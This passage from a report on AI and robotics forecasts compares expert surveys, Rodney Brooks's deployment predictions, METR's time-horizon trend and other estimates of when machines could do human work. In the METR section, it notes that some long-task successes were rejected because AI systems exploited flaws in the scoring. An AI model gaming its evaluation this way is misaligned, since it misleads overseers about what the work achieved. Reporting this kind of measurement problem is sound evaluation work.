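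A hypothetical example illustrates the delay. Suppose factories make 20,000 capable robots in the first year, and 300 million robots working nearly around the clock could do the jobs of a billion people. If output doubles every year, the total reaches 300 million in about 14 years. If output grows by 38% a year, it takes about 27 years. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) calls that growth very high for any complex technology.

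ESPAI's milestones require only that machines could be built to work unaided and for less than a person, so they depend on reliability and cost, not on how many robots are in use. Metaculus forecasters give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. At $20,000, a robot that lasted 6,000 working hours would cost about $3.30 an hour, plus energy and repairs. However, how often it needs help can matter more than its price. If someone earning $30 an hour had to stand by to help it, the total would be over $33 an hour, but if that person could look after ten robots, it would be about $6.30 for each.

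### How Brooks reasons about deployment

Brooks has built robots for decades. One company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and another sold factories thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the debate over humanoids. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every January until 2050.

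In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks looks at how long earlier technologies took to spread. He allows 10 to 20 years for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, and hardware takes longer. The technologies that reshaped the world's economy, such as electricity in homes and container shipping, each needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. Hype, the fourth time scale, can build within months, and Brooks thinks people go wrong by expecting the other three stages to happen as quickly.

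Self-driving cars are Brooks's main example. He first saw a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987. A 2007 race for such cars persuaded people that they might be practical, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of the taxis now run by Waymo, Google's sister company. By the summer of 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks also describes an idea from his own research that took thirty years to start becoming practical and is now used in drones and mobile robots.

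When a reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always believe their own time is different. His warning is fair but not conclusive. The past cases include both fast and slow ones, and he admits that the growth of Falcon 9 launches surprised him. AI could also shorten the research stage by helping engineers design robots, which no earlier technology did to the same extent.

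### The scorecard

Most of Brooks's predictions give the earliest year in which something could happen. The table shows his predictions about driverless taxis and about robots that work in or around homes, with their status in his mid-year scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Predicted in 2018 | Not before | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Scored correct early |
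| Driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area, in one major US city | 2032 | Open, though Waymo's service resembles it |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, "I hope!") | Open |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No laboratory demonstration |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Scored correct early |
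| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration; the 2028 date scored correct early |

Brooks scored three of his forecasts for 2028 eighteen months early because he saw no way for the events to happen in time. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty cities and prove him wrong. In May 2026 it stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

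This record is less impressive than it looks, because a "not before" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. If Brooks had predicted "not before 2200" for every household robot, those predictions would also be correct so far. His predictions are useful evidence against claims of imminent success, but they don't include a median year to compare with survey results.

Of Brooks's predictions, the one about driverless taxis is the most relevant to jobs and came closest to failing. He had predicted that such a service would arrive no earlier than 2032, but in January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one. He still doesn't count it, because people help the cars. Remote staff direct a car when its software can't determine which way to go, and Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

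A power cut on 20 December 2025 showed this dependence. Waymo's software can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but its cars sometimes send staff a confirmation request. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked junctions.

Brooks is right that this service isn't driverless in the sense most people meant in 2018, and it wouldn't meet ESPAI's requirement for unaided machines. The distinction matters less to taxi drivers, because if one remote worker can support many cars, most driving jobs can disappear before the cars are fully independent. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business makes money.

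Brooks's case about household robots is stronger. A four-year-old can walk through an unfamiliar, cluttered house, climb the stairs and open a door with a strange handle. In January 2026 Brooks knew of no home robot that had shown it could cope with clutter and even a single step. Caring for elderly people is harder still, because the robot has to support a person's weight and respond as it shifts. Heavier walking robots are dangerous if they fall, while the lighter ones that many companies now build are too weak to hold anyone up.

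He also predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Most developers train robots on what a task looks like, which he thinks leaves out the forces and touch that people rely on when they handle things. Suction grippers, by contrast, have become much better over the past eight years at picking goods from jumbled piles. He expects the successful machines to be specialised, many of them on wheels. Specialised machines would be enough for FAOL, which requires machines for every occupation but not a single machine that can do them all.

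### How much housework experts thought machines could do

A survey of specialists provides a check on Brooks's individual view. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan how much of the time spent on 17 household tasks could be automated within five and ten years. The researchers had identified 285 experts from universities, corporate research and business, and tried to include similar numbers of women and men. The survey ran from September 2020 to June 2021, so its ten-year forecasts are for 2030 and 2031.

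The experts answered alone, then saw a summary of everyone's answers with written explanations from those who gave the highest and lowest figures. In the next round, 57 of the 65 changed at least some of their estimates, and the spread narrowed a little.

| Task | Automatable in five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
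| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 27% | 39% |

These figures are shares of time saved, not the chance that a robot can do the whole job. A forecast of 47% for dishes doesn't imply a roughly even chance of a machine that clears the table, washes up and puts everything away. The definition of automation also included any use of AI, and software can partly take over the top three tasks (grocery shopping, using services and other shopping) without a robot.

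Individual experts' average ten-year forecasts ranged from 9% to 72%. Experts in the UK expected 42% on average, and those in Japan 36%. Men were more optimistic than women in the UK but slightly less optimistic in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest one possible interpretation, that many Japanese men in such jobs do little housework and so see little demand for automating it. Experts in corporate research and development, who are perhaps closest to the engineering, gave the lowest average of the three professional groups, at 35%. The study included only 65 people, chosen through searches and personal contacts, so these differences may not hold for AI experts generally.

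The experts were asked to estimate only technical feasibility, but many explained their low figures for care by saying that parents and society wouldn't accept automation. Their forecasts for care therefore mix feasibility with adoption, and the answers to ESPAI's question on FAOL may do the same.

The five-year forecasts reached their target dates between September 2025 and June 2026, and for physical chores they look too high. The experts had expected 24% of the time spent caring for an adult to be automatable by then, but Brooks found no robot that could reliably do even one of the main tasks of elderly care, such as helping someone out of bed. Reminders and monitoring might account for some of that 24%, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

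Even so, the survey doesn't support very long forecasts. On average, the experts expected 27 percentage points of progress in the first five years and 12 in the next five. If the slower pace continued, the remaining 61 points would take about 26 more years, until the late 2050s. Physical childcare would take until the late 2070s, and interacting with a child, the slowest task at that pace, until the early 2080s. The experts didn't forecast beyond ten years, and the last part of each task may be the hardest, but progress would have to slow drastically for housework to take centuries.

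### Household robots in the scenarios for 2030

More recent forecasts are bolder. Even in the slowest of LEAP's three scenarios for the end of 2030, some homes have robots that can load a dishwasher, though the robots need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance.

According to the blog Bayesian Investor, when Karger and colleagues asked about similar scenarios, superforecasters gave slow progress a 45% chance and the other groups gave it 38% to 41%. The blog's author, also a superforecaster, gave slow progress a 3% chance and rapid progress 49% in LEAP's own February 2026 version of the scenarios.

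In the moderate scenario, household robots wash dishes as fast as people. Taken literally, every group's answers imply that this is more likely than not within five years, but respondents probably didn't mean that. Each scenario also covers scientific research and software, so someone who expected dramatic progress in those areas could choose "moderate" while doubting the part about dishes.

Forecasts for household robots alone are later. In the discussion of titotal's post on LEAP, Yarrow Bouchard cited a Metaculus median of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot. Bouchard also cited Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who expected a humanoid for household chores to take about another decade, until around 2035. Both dates are compatible with Brooks's forecast that an expensive robot that can get around a home would arrive no earlier than 2030.

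### ESPAI's physical tasks and the robots of 2026

ESPAI included direct questions about physical work. The wiring forecast below comes from the 2023 survey, and the others are combined forecasts from 2016. For the two occupations, the combined forecasts are slightly later than the median answers given earlier.

| Task | Even odds by |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | About 2022 |
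| Drive trucks for a living | 2027 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | About 2028 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | About 2040 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 |

Checking such forecasts requires separating what a robot has done on camera from what it does every day for a customer. Brooks (2025) makes this complaint in his title, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*. A company can rehearse a task in one room, film it many times and publish the best attempt. At the start of 2026 he noted that humanoid companies' videos showed robots handling objects painfully slowly, usually with a simple pinch. When the companies demonstrated handling in person, a human operator was controlling the robot.

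A robot that folds a shirt slowly shows that the task is possible, but it doesn't meet ESPAI's standard, which includes the speed of a shop worker. No robot had met that standard by 2022, and the slow handling that Brooks describes suggests that general-purpose machines were still well short of it at the end of 2025. The respondents were too optimistic about folding laundry, one of the simplest physical tasks on their list.

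The 2027 forecast for truck driving may be roughly right. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers every day, which is far better evidence than any video. But a truck driver's job also includes freeways, bad weather and awkward loading yards. Waymo's retreat from freeways in 2026 and its reliance on remote staff suggest that trucks that can do the whole job unaided and more cheaply than people may arrive after 2027, though perhaps not long after.

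The race is a poor test of progress towards automating work, because it requires speed and balance but no use of hands, and very few jobs consist of running. Brooks points out that robots that dance and somersault do so on hard floors, after training for those exact conditions. A robot that won on city streets would need excellent legs and motors, but it might still be unable to pick up a cable.

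Wiring a house requires dexterous hands, and Brooks hopes that robot hands of this kind will be generally available by 2040. ESPAI's respondents gave a 50% chance that a robot could wire a house by the same year. If Brooks is right, 2040 looks somewhat early for the wiring, because it leaves no time between the hands becoming generally available and robots doing skilled work in awkward spaces. However, ESPAI requires only that a leading laboratory could build the machine, which might happen years before the hands are in general use.

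Surgery looks further from automation. Surgeons steer the robots now common in operating theatres, so these don't count as unaided machines. A robot that replaced the surgeon would need to be extremely reliable and able to feel and control forces on soft tissue, an ability similar to the one Brooks says robots for elderly care lack. The 2023 respondents still expected surgeons to become automatable later than 2047, and nothing in the commercial record contradicts that forecast.

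Humanoid robots have little record of real-world use. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) reports that manufacturers, mostly in China, made ten times as many in 2025 as the year before, but real-world use rose by only 10%. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) attributes the slow adoption to cost, complexity, energy use, safety and poor training data. Safety is difficult partly because cutting the power with a red button, as on factory robots, could make a two-legged robot fall on the person who pressed it.

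Professional forecasters disagree about how quickly robots will become capable of physical work. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because they are expensive and their speed and dexterity are still limited. Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost inevitably be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Both could be right, because a robot that can handle a warehouse's flat floors and standard boxes may not be able to work in a bathroom.

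### A lag of decades

The best evidence that machines will take a very long time to take over human work is the history of robot hands. Brooks said in 2018 that he had seen no improvement in widely used robot hands for 40 years. The reply Hanson received about robotic grasping implied a wait of about two thousand years if progress continued at the same rate.

But robot builders no longer face the conditions that produced that record. Brooks notes that smartphones have made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters have done the same for motors and batteries, and a $3 processor now outperforms the main processor of a robot from 15 years ago. Much of the billions of dollars going into humanoid robots may be wasted, but the money pays for far more attempts than the field could make before. Engineers can also sometimes automate a job without building a dexterous robotic hand, as they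 have with suction grippers.

Brooks's own time scales don't add up to centuries either. If an ability has no solid laboratory demonstration today, his usual ten to twenty years would put the first one between 2036 and 2046. Allowing at least 20 more years for wide use and then 50 for reshaping the economy gives a date between 2106 and 2116 at the earliest, which is close to ESPAI's median for FAOL. However, most of that time is for adoption, which FAOL respondents were told to ignore. His 2017 answer of well over 100 years was also about conscious machines.

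Forecasts for physical work should therefore be perhaps one to four decades later than forecasts for office work, and later still if they concern when people will lose the jobs. ESPAI's respondents expected no such lag in 2023. They thought a robot would be able to wire a house two years before AI could write a high-quality machine learning paper. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI will be able to do most of their work by 2030, the respondents had the order wrong. The longest delays are likely in work such as lifting a frail person or looking after a toddler, where a machine has to handle a human body safely every time. A few such jobs could push the date when machines can do every occupation to the 2070s or later, long after they can do most other physical work.

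## Forecasts from measured performance on work tasks

Researchers can test AI systems on programming and office tasks that people have also done. If the systems do better each year, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when they will reach a level that seems high enough to replace a worker. This method doesn't require polling experts or estimating the brain's computing power. But forecasters still have to choose that level, and they disagree about it far more than about the measurements.

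### Timing people, then testing machines

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the system itself usually works several times faster.

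To time most of the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

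chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s* equals one quarter. With an *h* of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours if *s* is 1 and 45 minutes if *s* is 0.5.

At the length of its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

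### Four months or seven

The horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives.

| System | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
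| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The horizon of the best systems has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but growth has been faster recently. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an unofficial summary from October 2026, gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, or just over four months, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

Extending the trend takes one formula:

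time to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

In May 2026 METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so reaching it would take 5.75 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that would take about 40 months, until September 2029, and if it doubles every four months, 23 months, until April 2028. If the present horizon were actually a tenth as long, reaching a working month would take another 3.3 doublings, adding 13 months on the faster trend and 23 on the slower one.

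The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of over eight hours because the systems had exploited flaws in the scoring.

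The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of growth on the faster trend. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possibility that remains untested.

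Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, and some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 came from passing through this easier range. But the horizon also rose from one hour to about twelve between February 2025 and February 2026, doubling every three to four months, and all of that growth was above the easier range.

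### What the LEAP panel expected

LEAP's panellists forecast this measure in the survey that produced their AGI dates. The median expert gave even odds that some system would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. The median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

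The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR published the 3.1-hour result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so the best system was already within the range the three groups expected for December, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which is less than six months at the recent pace and about ten months at the older one. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about three years for the record not to reach eight hours until the middle of 2030.

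Systems had probably passed eight hours by the autumn of 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best system on 1 September. He based this on scores from Epoch AI's index of general capability, so it is not a METR measurement. METR's own tasks had become too easy to settle the matter, and from May METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

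METR responded to this problem in November with longer tasks and more open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), growth on tasks that a computer can check is still exponential. AI systems did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

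### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the value that a measured trend would have at that milestone, then project effective computing, including AI's help to its own developers, to estimate when the trend will reach that value.

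At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizon as the trend. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 3.1 hours to one year takes 9.3 doublings, or about three years if each doubling takes four months. Reaching a three-year horizon takes only about six months more. The choice of target therefore affects the forecast less than it may seem to, provided that some finite horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps none is, since a system might complete enormous well-defined tasks and still be unable to run a software project.

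In August the group added two other trends: the revenue of the leading AI developer, and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, subtracting one because an uplift of 1 means no help. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

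The starting speed-up is hard to establish. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4 times in an internal survey in April 2026, while a METR study published in February found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the forecast date by about a year, to the spring of 2029.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, combined the three trends and then adjusted the results by judgement:

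| Automated coder, forecasts of August 2026 | 10% | Median | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters work together and share a model, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. All three assume that nobody deliberately slows the technology down.

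Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because the time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed. By August, his median was November 2027.

The largest revision came in November 2026, when all the forecasters said that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's forecast had moved at least two years earlier in three months. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

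Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. They inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%. Simple extrapolations then led to dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When the full model was restricted to futures that match the 1.7 figure, its median was February 2027.

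This is a lot to base on one estimate for one company, especially as METR had to publish its report with much of the evidence redacted. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. However, the developers' plans are nearly as ambitious. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that take a few days, and reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

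### Office work beyond software

METR's tasks come mostly from programming and related fields. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, covers far more of the economy. The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation and kept those for which a language model could plausibly cut the time needed by at least 10%. They then tested 41 models on examples of more than 6,000 of these tasks.

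People with experience in the job made over 60,000 evaluations, scoring each answer from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at just under 50%.

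The models' success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points when a task would take a person ten times longer, so they did nearly as well on a day's work as on an hour's. Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide, in which AI gets somewhat better at everything each year and workers are unlikely to see it go from useless to excellent at their jobs within months.

A time horizon summarises such a flat curve badly. For the models as a whole, the fitted equation gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. The flatness also explains why the estimated doubling time, 2.7 months, is even shorter than METR's. Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by about two percentage points, and the models were gaining eight to ten points a year, so they made up the difference in a few months.

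The failure rate is a better guide for forecasting. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, the success rate in 2030 will be 88–97% at the lowest standard, depending on the length of the task, and 78–91% for work better than an average employee's. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because computing power may grow more slowly and algorithms may improve more slowly.

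The Remote Labor Index is a harder test that uses whole projects clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is large, but two measurements are too few to project a trend.

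### From tasks to jobs

METR warns that a system with an eight-hour horizon could not automate all jobs. The professionals it timed were new to each task, so someone familiar with the work would finish sooner. Its tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own daily work, which is much less tidy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only a quarter of complex programming tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

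Naam argues from such data that the well-known trends are badly misleading. Comparing the same models at 80% success, he finds that horizons based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. His central estimate for OpenAI's best internal horizon works out to about 12 minutes, and he finds that this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies.

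The gap looks larger at the 80% standard than it would at 50%. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% horizon of more than two hours, even if its 80% horizon is only 12 minutes. Those figures fit the success-curve formula with an *s* of about 0.5. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on AI companies' internal tasks at only a half or a third of the 50% horizon on METR's tasks. Some internal tasks may also be impossible as written. If a fifth of them were, no system or person could score above 80%.

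Even so, Naam is right about what matters to an employer. A worker who gets one task in five wrong needs someone to check everything, and ESPAI's milestones require machines that work unaided. If a job consists of 20 tasks a week and a machine succeeds at 95% of them, it fails about once a week and has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing a week without failure. Whether it can replace the person depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone notices it. A wrong dose in a prescription may be harder to fix than a bad paragraph in a newsletter.

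Ease of checking also affects which abilities improve fastest. Developers train systems by rewarding correct results, which works best where a computer can recognise them. Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to management or teaching assumes that the acceleration will extend to such work.

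None of these measures covers physical work. Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical tasks, so their 88–97% figure applies to the written part of a job.

### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil accepts that AI is improving quickly but expects full automation to take decades. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Epoch AI, 2025), he explained why he disagreed with forecasts like *AI 2027*. His median estimate for the automation of all remote work was around 2045.

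One of his reasons is that impressive results in some fields are weak evidence of progress in the rest. Chess and algebra have long been easier for machines than things people do effortlessly, such as keeping track of a messy situation over weeks. If the remaining abilities are the ones that are harder for machines, a trend in the easier ones will reach its target long before machines can do the whole job.

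He also doubts that AI can accelerate its own development very much. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power, which depends on chip factories and power stations. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, making all the other work instantaneous would only double the speed of research. Any further speedup would have to wait for more hardware, and the economy can expand the hardware supply only at a limited rate.

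The evidence from 2026 counts partly against Erdil. METR's estimate for Anthropic, though its range is wide, implies more acceleration from AI than even the AI Futures Project's model had predicted. But a speed-up of 1.7 is also what you would expect on the way to a ceiling of two. Nobody knows yet whether the figure will go on to reach five or ten, which is what would show whether Erdil or the AI Futures Project is right. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks are the kind of unevenness Erdil predicted.

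### Beside the surveys

| Forecast | What machines would be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI research without people | Probably 2027, if nobody slows it |
| METR's trend, extended | Month-long software tasks, 80% of the time | April 2028 to September 2029 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Most text tasks, just well enough | 2030 |
| Erdil, 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 |
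| ESPAI, 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | 2047 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Every occupation (FAOL) | 2116 |

The forecasts disagree most about AI research. ESPAI's respondents expected machines to replace AI researchers some time after 2047, and the AI Futures Project expects it about twenty years sooner. Differences in definition explain little of this gap, because both forecasts are about the same occupation. The respondents answered in 2023, when the best system's 50% horizon was about four minutes. By early 2026, the best system's horizon was about 200 times longer.

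Mertens and colleagues' projection conflicts less with the surveys than the dates suggest. In 2018, Gruetzemacher's respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks, including physical ones, by about 2043. A machine that produces acceptable text nine times out of ten in 2030 would be compatible with that forecast. It would even be compatible with HLMI in 2047, if fixing the remaining failures and developing capable robots takes another 17 years.

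The forecasts of LEAP's experts are harder to reconcile with the measured trends. Their answers imply an overall median date in the late 2050s for AGI, which LEAP defines without physical work, whereas Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 most answers on text tasks will be better than an average worker's. LEAP does set a higher bar, since machines must beat the top tenth of professionals in every office occupation. But in the same survey, the experts expected machines to reach the eight-hour software horizon in 2030, and they probably reached it in the autumn of 2026. If the experts underestimated progress elsewhere by a similar amount, their date for AGI is also too late.

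## How the forecasts have fared so far

LEAP's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030, but it probably did so in the autumn of 2026. A single miss could be bad luck, but other forecasts whose dates have passed, some made more than seventy years ago, show which events forecasters tend to expect too late and which too early.

### Turing, Simon and Michie

Alan Turing made two forecasts about his test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he predicted that in about fifty years a machine would fool the average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a harder version with no questions barred, and Turing said it would be at least 100 years before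 a machine passed.

No machine met Turing's first forecast by 2000. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was instructed to play a persona, so the forecast was more than two decades too early. His second forecast is for 2052. The five-minute result doesn't show that it has been met, because it concerns an unrestricted test, in which an expert could question the machine for days.

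Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His forecast is close to HLMI, but without the condition on cost. The deadline passed in 1985, and more than forty years later machines still can't do every job. Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, and he expected people to stay in work.

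By 1972, if not earlier, Simon's optimism was not the consensus of his field. That year Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, and he published the answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Most said 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years. The 20-year forecast was wrong. The 50-year forecast was for 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, but ChatGPT fell well short of an adult's general ability. The forecast of more than 50 years has been right so far, but like Brooks's "not before" dates, it is hard to get wrong because it is open-ended.

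### Code, essays and mathematics in ESPAI

ESPAI's respondents gave dates for much narrower events, many of which have now happened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the first wave's forecasts for 32 tasks. For six tasks that don't need a robot, the table compares the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance with the year in which AI first did the task. It leaves out the 2022 wave, whose dates were close to those of 2023.

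| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | By 2033 | About 2021 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | By 2033 | About 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | By 2033 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By 2033 | 2025 |
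| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2042 to 2047 | 2026, at least in part |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | After 2047 | September 2026 |

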